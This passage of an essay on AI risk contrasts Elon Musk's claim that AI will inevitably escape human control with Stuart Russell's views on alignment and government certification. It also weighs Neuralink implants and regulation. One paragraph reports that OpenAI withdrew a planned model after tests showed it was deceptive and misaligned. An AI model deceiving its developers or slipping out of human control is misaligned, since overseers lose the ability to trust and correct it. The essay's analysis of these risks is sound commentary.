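Musk went further in August 2026, after SpaceX bought the coding start-up Cursor for $60 billion. In a video meeting, he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relates another part of that report, in which Musk said that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control and that SpaceX therefore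 had to build it before other companies did. His exact words are uncertain because The Information relied on five anonymous insiders, according to *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). But Musk said much the same about control on the record, to both Minton Beddoes and Isaacson.

Landymore thinks the argument makes no sense, because if nobody will be able to control the AI, it doesn't matter who builds it first. Musk's answer, which he gave to Isaacson, is that someone who takes part may be able to correct the technology and push it in a better direction while it is still being developed. That influence could matter even if nobody can control the AI later, just as the way parents raise their children still matters once the children are grown.

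That answer defends Musk's decision to build AI but weakens his case for implants. Like Russell's argument, it assumes that a machine beyond human control can still be good or bad for people depending on how engineers build it. If Musk can make superintelligent AI safe enough by giving it the right character, people will be safe without brain surgery.

If instead he cannot, and dangerous AI really is about five years away, implants would have to protect people, and enough people would need to have them. Musk planned to start high-volume production in 2026. Carolina Aguilar, who runs a competing company, told The Debrief that she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands, and perhaps tens of thousands eventually. Even if Neuralink immediately began implanting 50,000 people a year, it would reach 250,000 in five years, or roughly one person in 30,000. That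 is far short of the billions of merged people who Musk hopes would keep one another in check. Telling people to adapt to superintelligent AI by surgery is therefore less useful the sooner that AI arrives, because fewer of them could get implants in time.

One can also doubt that AI is inevitable. Musk's inability to stop it by himself does not show that governments could not. His story about OpenAI may even count against him, since in it a few people's decisions changed the course of the industry, though not as they intended. And Russell needs governments or companies only to prevent one way of building AI, not to stop it altogether.

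There is some evidence that they can hold back a particular system. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. However, one abandoned release does not show that the industry has changed how it builds AI. In February Fortune (2026) reported Russell's warning that big technology companies were gambling recklessly with the future of the species. In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he described a conversation with the head of a leading AI company who regarded a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because only then would governments regulate. Even this grim view implies that regulation is possible.

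A fuller account of Russell's remarks, in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), suggests that he has not come round to Musk's pessimism, although the headline of The Information's article could easily give that impression. Russell says that a machine that matches people perfectly and knows exactly what they want is unattainable. He regrets having popularised the word "alignment", partly because it makes people think that engineers can finish the job once and then leave the machine to run by itself. He still says that the standard model works in a laboratory, where a robot can do little more than go to the lift and greet a visitor, but fails when a powerful system acts in the world. He compares this failure to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and his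 family.

This is consistent with Russell's 2019 proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences. He and Musk now agree that people cannot perfectly control AI by giving it a perfect objective. Musk concludes that people should join in and hope for the best, while Russell concludes that engineers should stop building machines that depend on such an objective.

He also wants the state to enforce this. According to InternetUA, he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow the pace of AI development and called for mandatory government certification before any model goes on the market, as with passenger aircraft. In January, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies must prove their advanced AI to be safe and useful to people, but acknowledged that "safe" is hard to define for AI, whereas it is fairly simple to define for an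 aircraft. Without a definition, a regulator could refuse to certify a dangerous model but would have trouble telling a company what it must do to pass.
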